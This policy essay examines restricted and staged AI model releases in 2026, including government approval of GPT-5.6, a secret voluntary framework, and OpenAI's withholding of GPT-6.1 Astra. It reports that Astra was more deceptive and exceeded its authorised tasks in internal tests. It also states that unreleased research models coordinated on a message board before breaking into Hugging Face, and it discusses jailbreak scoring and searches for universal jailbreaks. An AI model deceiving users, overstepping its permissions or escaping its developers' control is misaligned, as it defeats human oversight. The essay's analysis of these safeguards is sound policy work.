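The episode led to a proposal for deciding such cases in advance. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take, and how easily people can find them. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably score low on the first two and high on the third, since it took only a simple request. A government and a company could still disagree about the total, but they would know which of the four scores they disagreed on.

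### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

While Anthropic was negotiating, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer".

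The preview began on 26 June with a small group of partners. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 of them had access through Amazon's cloud service. Everyone else got the model on 9 July, 13 days later.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company would watch whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The preview was well suited to checking for disruption to normal work, since a security firm whose requests keep getting blocked will notice and complain. Like any trial with cooperative firms, it was much less useful for checking whether the safeguards limited misuse.

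The preview was also too small to reveal rare failures. Suppose each of the 20 partners ran 1,000 tasks and saw no serious failures. By the rule of three, serious failures could still occur in up to 1.5 of every 10,000 tasks.

Most of the evidence about misuse came from OpenAI's testing outside the preview. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its Critical threshold. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders after the public release.

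Less is known about what happened between the preview and the public release. According to Mills, CAISI ran additional tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions but didn't say what they were, Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. Without knowing what changed, outsiders can't tell whether the changes fixed real weaknesses, which would have more than justified the two-week wait, and other developers can't learn from them.

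OpenAI accepted the restriction reluctantly. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders, and shouldn't become the norm. The restriction did little direct harm, since customers could keep using GPT-5.5 for 13 more days.

The restriction also applied only to the public model, so approving customers one by one did not give officials any control over the research models that OpenAI never meant to release. In the week that OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, those models were regrouping on their message board before breaking into Hugging Face.

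### A voluntary framework behind closed doors

The government presents these interventions as part of a voluntary arrangement. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, but it states that it does not create mandatory licensing. When Mills reported that OpenAI had received approval for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release.

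Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the arrangement is voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, he argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. The action against Anthropic very likely influenced OpenAI's decision.

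People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) repeated a prediction from earlier that month that the voluntary programme would in practice work as compulsory preapproval. None of this proves that the government would have punished OpenAI for refusing, but a company doesn't need proof of that to comply. OpenAI called the limited preview the strongest path to a wider release, which suggests that it expected the wider release to take longer if it refused.

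The administration finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, lists what outsiders still couldn't establish: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would exclude the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to test Fable 5 before its release and has some of the most experienced testers in the world.

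Semafor compares the state of AI testing to aviation in the 1920s and suggests that the secrecy may simply reflect the lack of a developed method to disclose. Some secrecy is also sensible, because developers could train their models for hacking tests if the list were published. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the standard a model has to meet, who decides whether it passes, and how long the decision may take.

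Conner worries more that the president could show favouritism by secretly approving one company's model and holding up a rival's. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to designate as a supply-chain risk, and Transformer suspected in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the June order was part of that dispute. Conner accepts that the order may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

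### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which broke the news, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

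The decision was unusual because the model failed on alignment, where no written threshold required OpenAI to stop. Persistence had also caused the trouble with the long-running model earlier in the year. This time internal tests revealed the problem before the public had access to the model, so learning from failure seems to have worked here.

Outside experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but didn't want to rely on a company's word alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. He also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests it had failed, because the underlying problem might remain.

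Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, because nobody would expect a carmaker to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, but acknowledged that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed by voluntary restraint. He said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see, and called for enforceable rules led by governments.

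Jain's remarks were about the public release and don't show whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. This matters a great deal because the model's fault is exceeding its permissions. OpenAI had paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models the week before, which may have limited internal use for a time.

Between GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI published its guidelines for training safety cases and arranged for outside organisations to examine its models' alignment. These steps improved its procedures, but to judge whether the new model itself is better, outsiders would need to see both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and on some new tests that OpenAI couldn't have trained for.

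Cancelling the release caused little disruption. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI made its announcement, and they waited a few weeks longer for something better. Skipping a release is much easier for a company that releases new models often than for one with a single big release a year.

### What the delays produced

The table compares the restrictions by whether anyone had set a measurable condition for ending them, and by what people learned while they lasted.

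| Case | Restriction | Condition set in advance | New evidence | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smaller versions first, for nearly nine months | None, only a date for review | Credibility scores, detection rates, no strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI's judgement that the last step was small |
| Mythos Preview | Staff for six weeks, then partners for nine | Sufficient safeguards, without a definition | Unwanted behaviour in staff use, and many software flaws | New safeguards and red-teaming |
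| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn for up to 19 days or longer | None made public | Comparison with weaker models, tests of a new classifier | Government approval after those tests |
| GPT-5.6 | Approved partners for 13 days | None made public | "Many changes", without details | Government tests and meetings |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | A company standard, without published figures | More deception and unauthorised action in internal tests | OpenAI's decision that the model fell short |

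None of these restrictions had a published, measurable exit criterion like a drug trial's. Anthropic came closest by naming what had to improve. Without such a criterion, it is hard to tell whether a stage ended because the evidence was good or because people were impatient.

GPT-2's staged release produced the clearest published evidence at each stage, although GPT-2 was by far the least dangerous of these models. OpenAI had months between versions, outside researchers could publish what they found, and the company had little revenue at stake. The stages in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and companies and officials kept much of what they learned private.

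Anthropic learned the most about Mythos Preview itself from its own staff's use of the model. Partners mostly learned about their own software, which was the purpose of giving them access, and the delay did more than postpone release if defenders used it to make repairs. GPT-5.6's preview looks more like a pure delay from outside, though Altman's unexplained changes may have been important. The last months of GPT-2's restriction provided little new knowledge or useful time, because a copy of the full model was already available.

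### What an ordinary release would have done

The absence of a disaster does not show that these restrictions worked. Each developer released its model only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the public had got the same model on the first day.

OpenAI's lack of evidence that GPT-2 was misused has at least three possible explanations. The restriction may have prevented misuse, the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it without OpenAI noticing. The full version has been public since November 2019 and didn't cause the flood of fake news that OpenAI had feared, which favours the explanation that the model was too weak. But researchers had nine months to prepare before then, and anyone who wanted to mass-produce text soon had better models.

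Developers restrict the models that worry them most, so comparing restricted models with ordinary releases doesn't show whether restrictions work. Suppose that dangerous models cause ten incidents each if released normally and five if released in stages, while safe models cause one. If companies stage only the dangerous ones, staged releases will average five incidents and ordinary releases one. Staging would appear to increase incidents fivefold, even though it halved them for the dangerous models. Incident counts from real releases are hard to interpret for the same reason.

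The closest thing to an experiment happened by accident, when Fable 5 was available for three days, unavailable for 19 and then available again. If Fable 5 was making attacks easier, attacks should have fallen while it was unavailable and risen after it returned. This comparison is unreliable because three days is too short to measure a normal rate of attacks, attackers had other models to use in the meantime, and Fable 5 came back with a different classifier. Victims also often discover attacks long after they happen.

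Deployment simulation could estimate some of the harm avoided by cancelling a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could have GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 respond to the same past conversations and publish how often each deceived a user or exceeded its permissions. The comparison would not capture the rarest and worst harms.

Developers could learn more from future stages by designing them as experiments. If 200 organisations qualify for early access and a company can support only 100, it could choose by lottery and compare how quickly organisations with and without access repair their software. Any difference beyond chance would come from early access rather than from better security teams. This would measure the benefit to defenders, but not how much misuse the restriction prevents, because a criminal who gets hold of the model can attack organisations in both groups.
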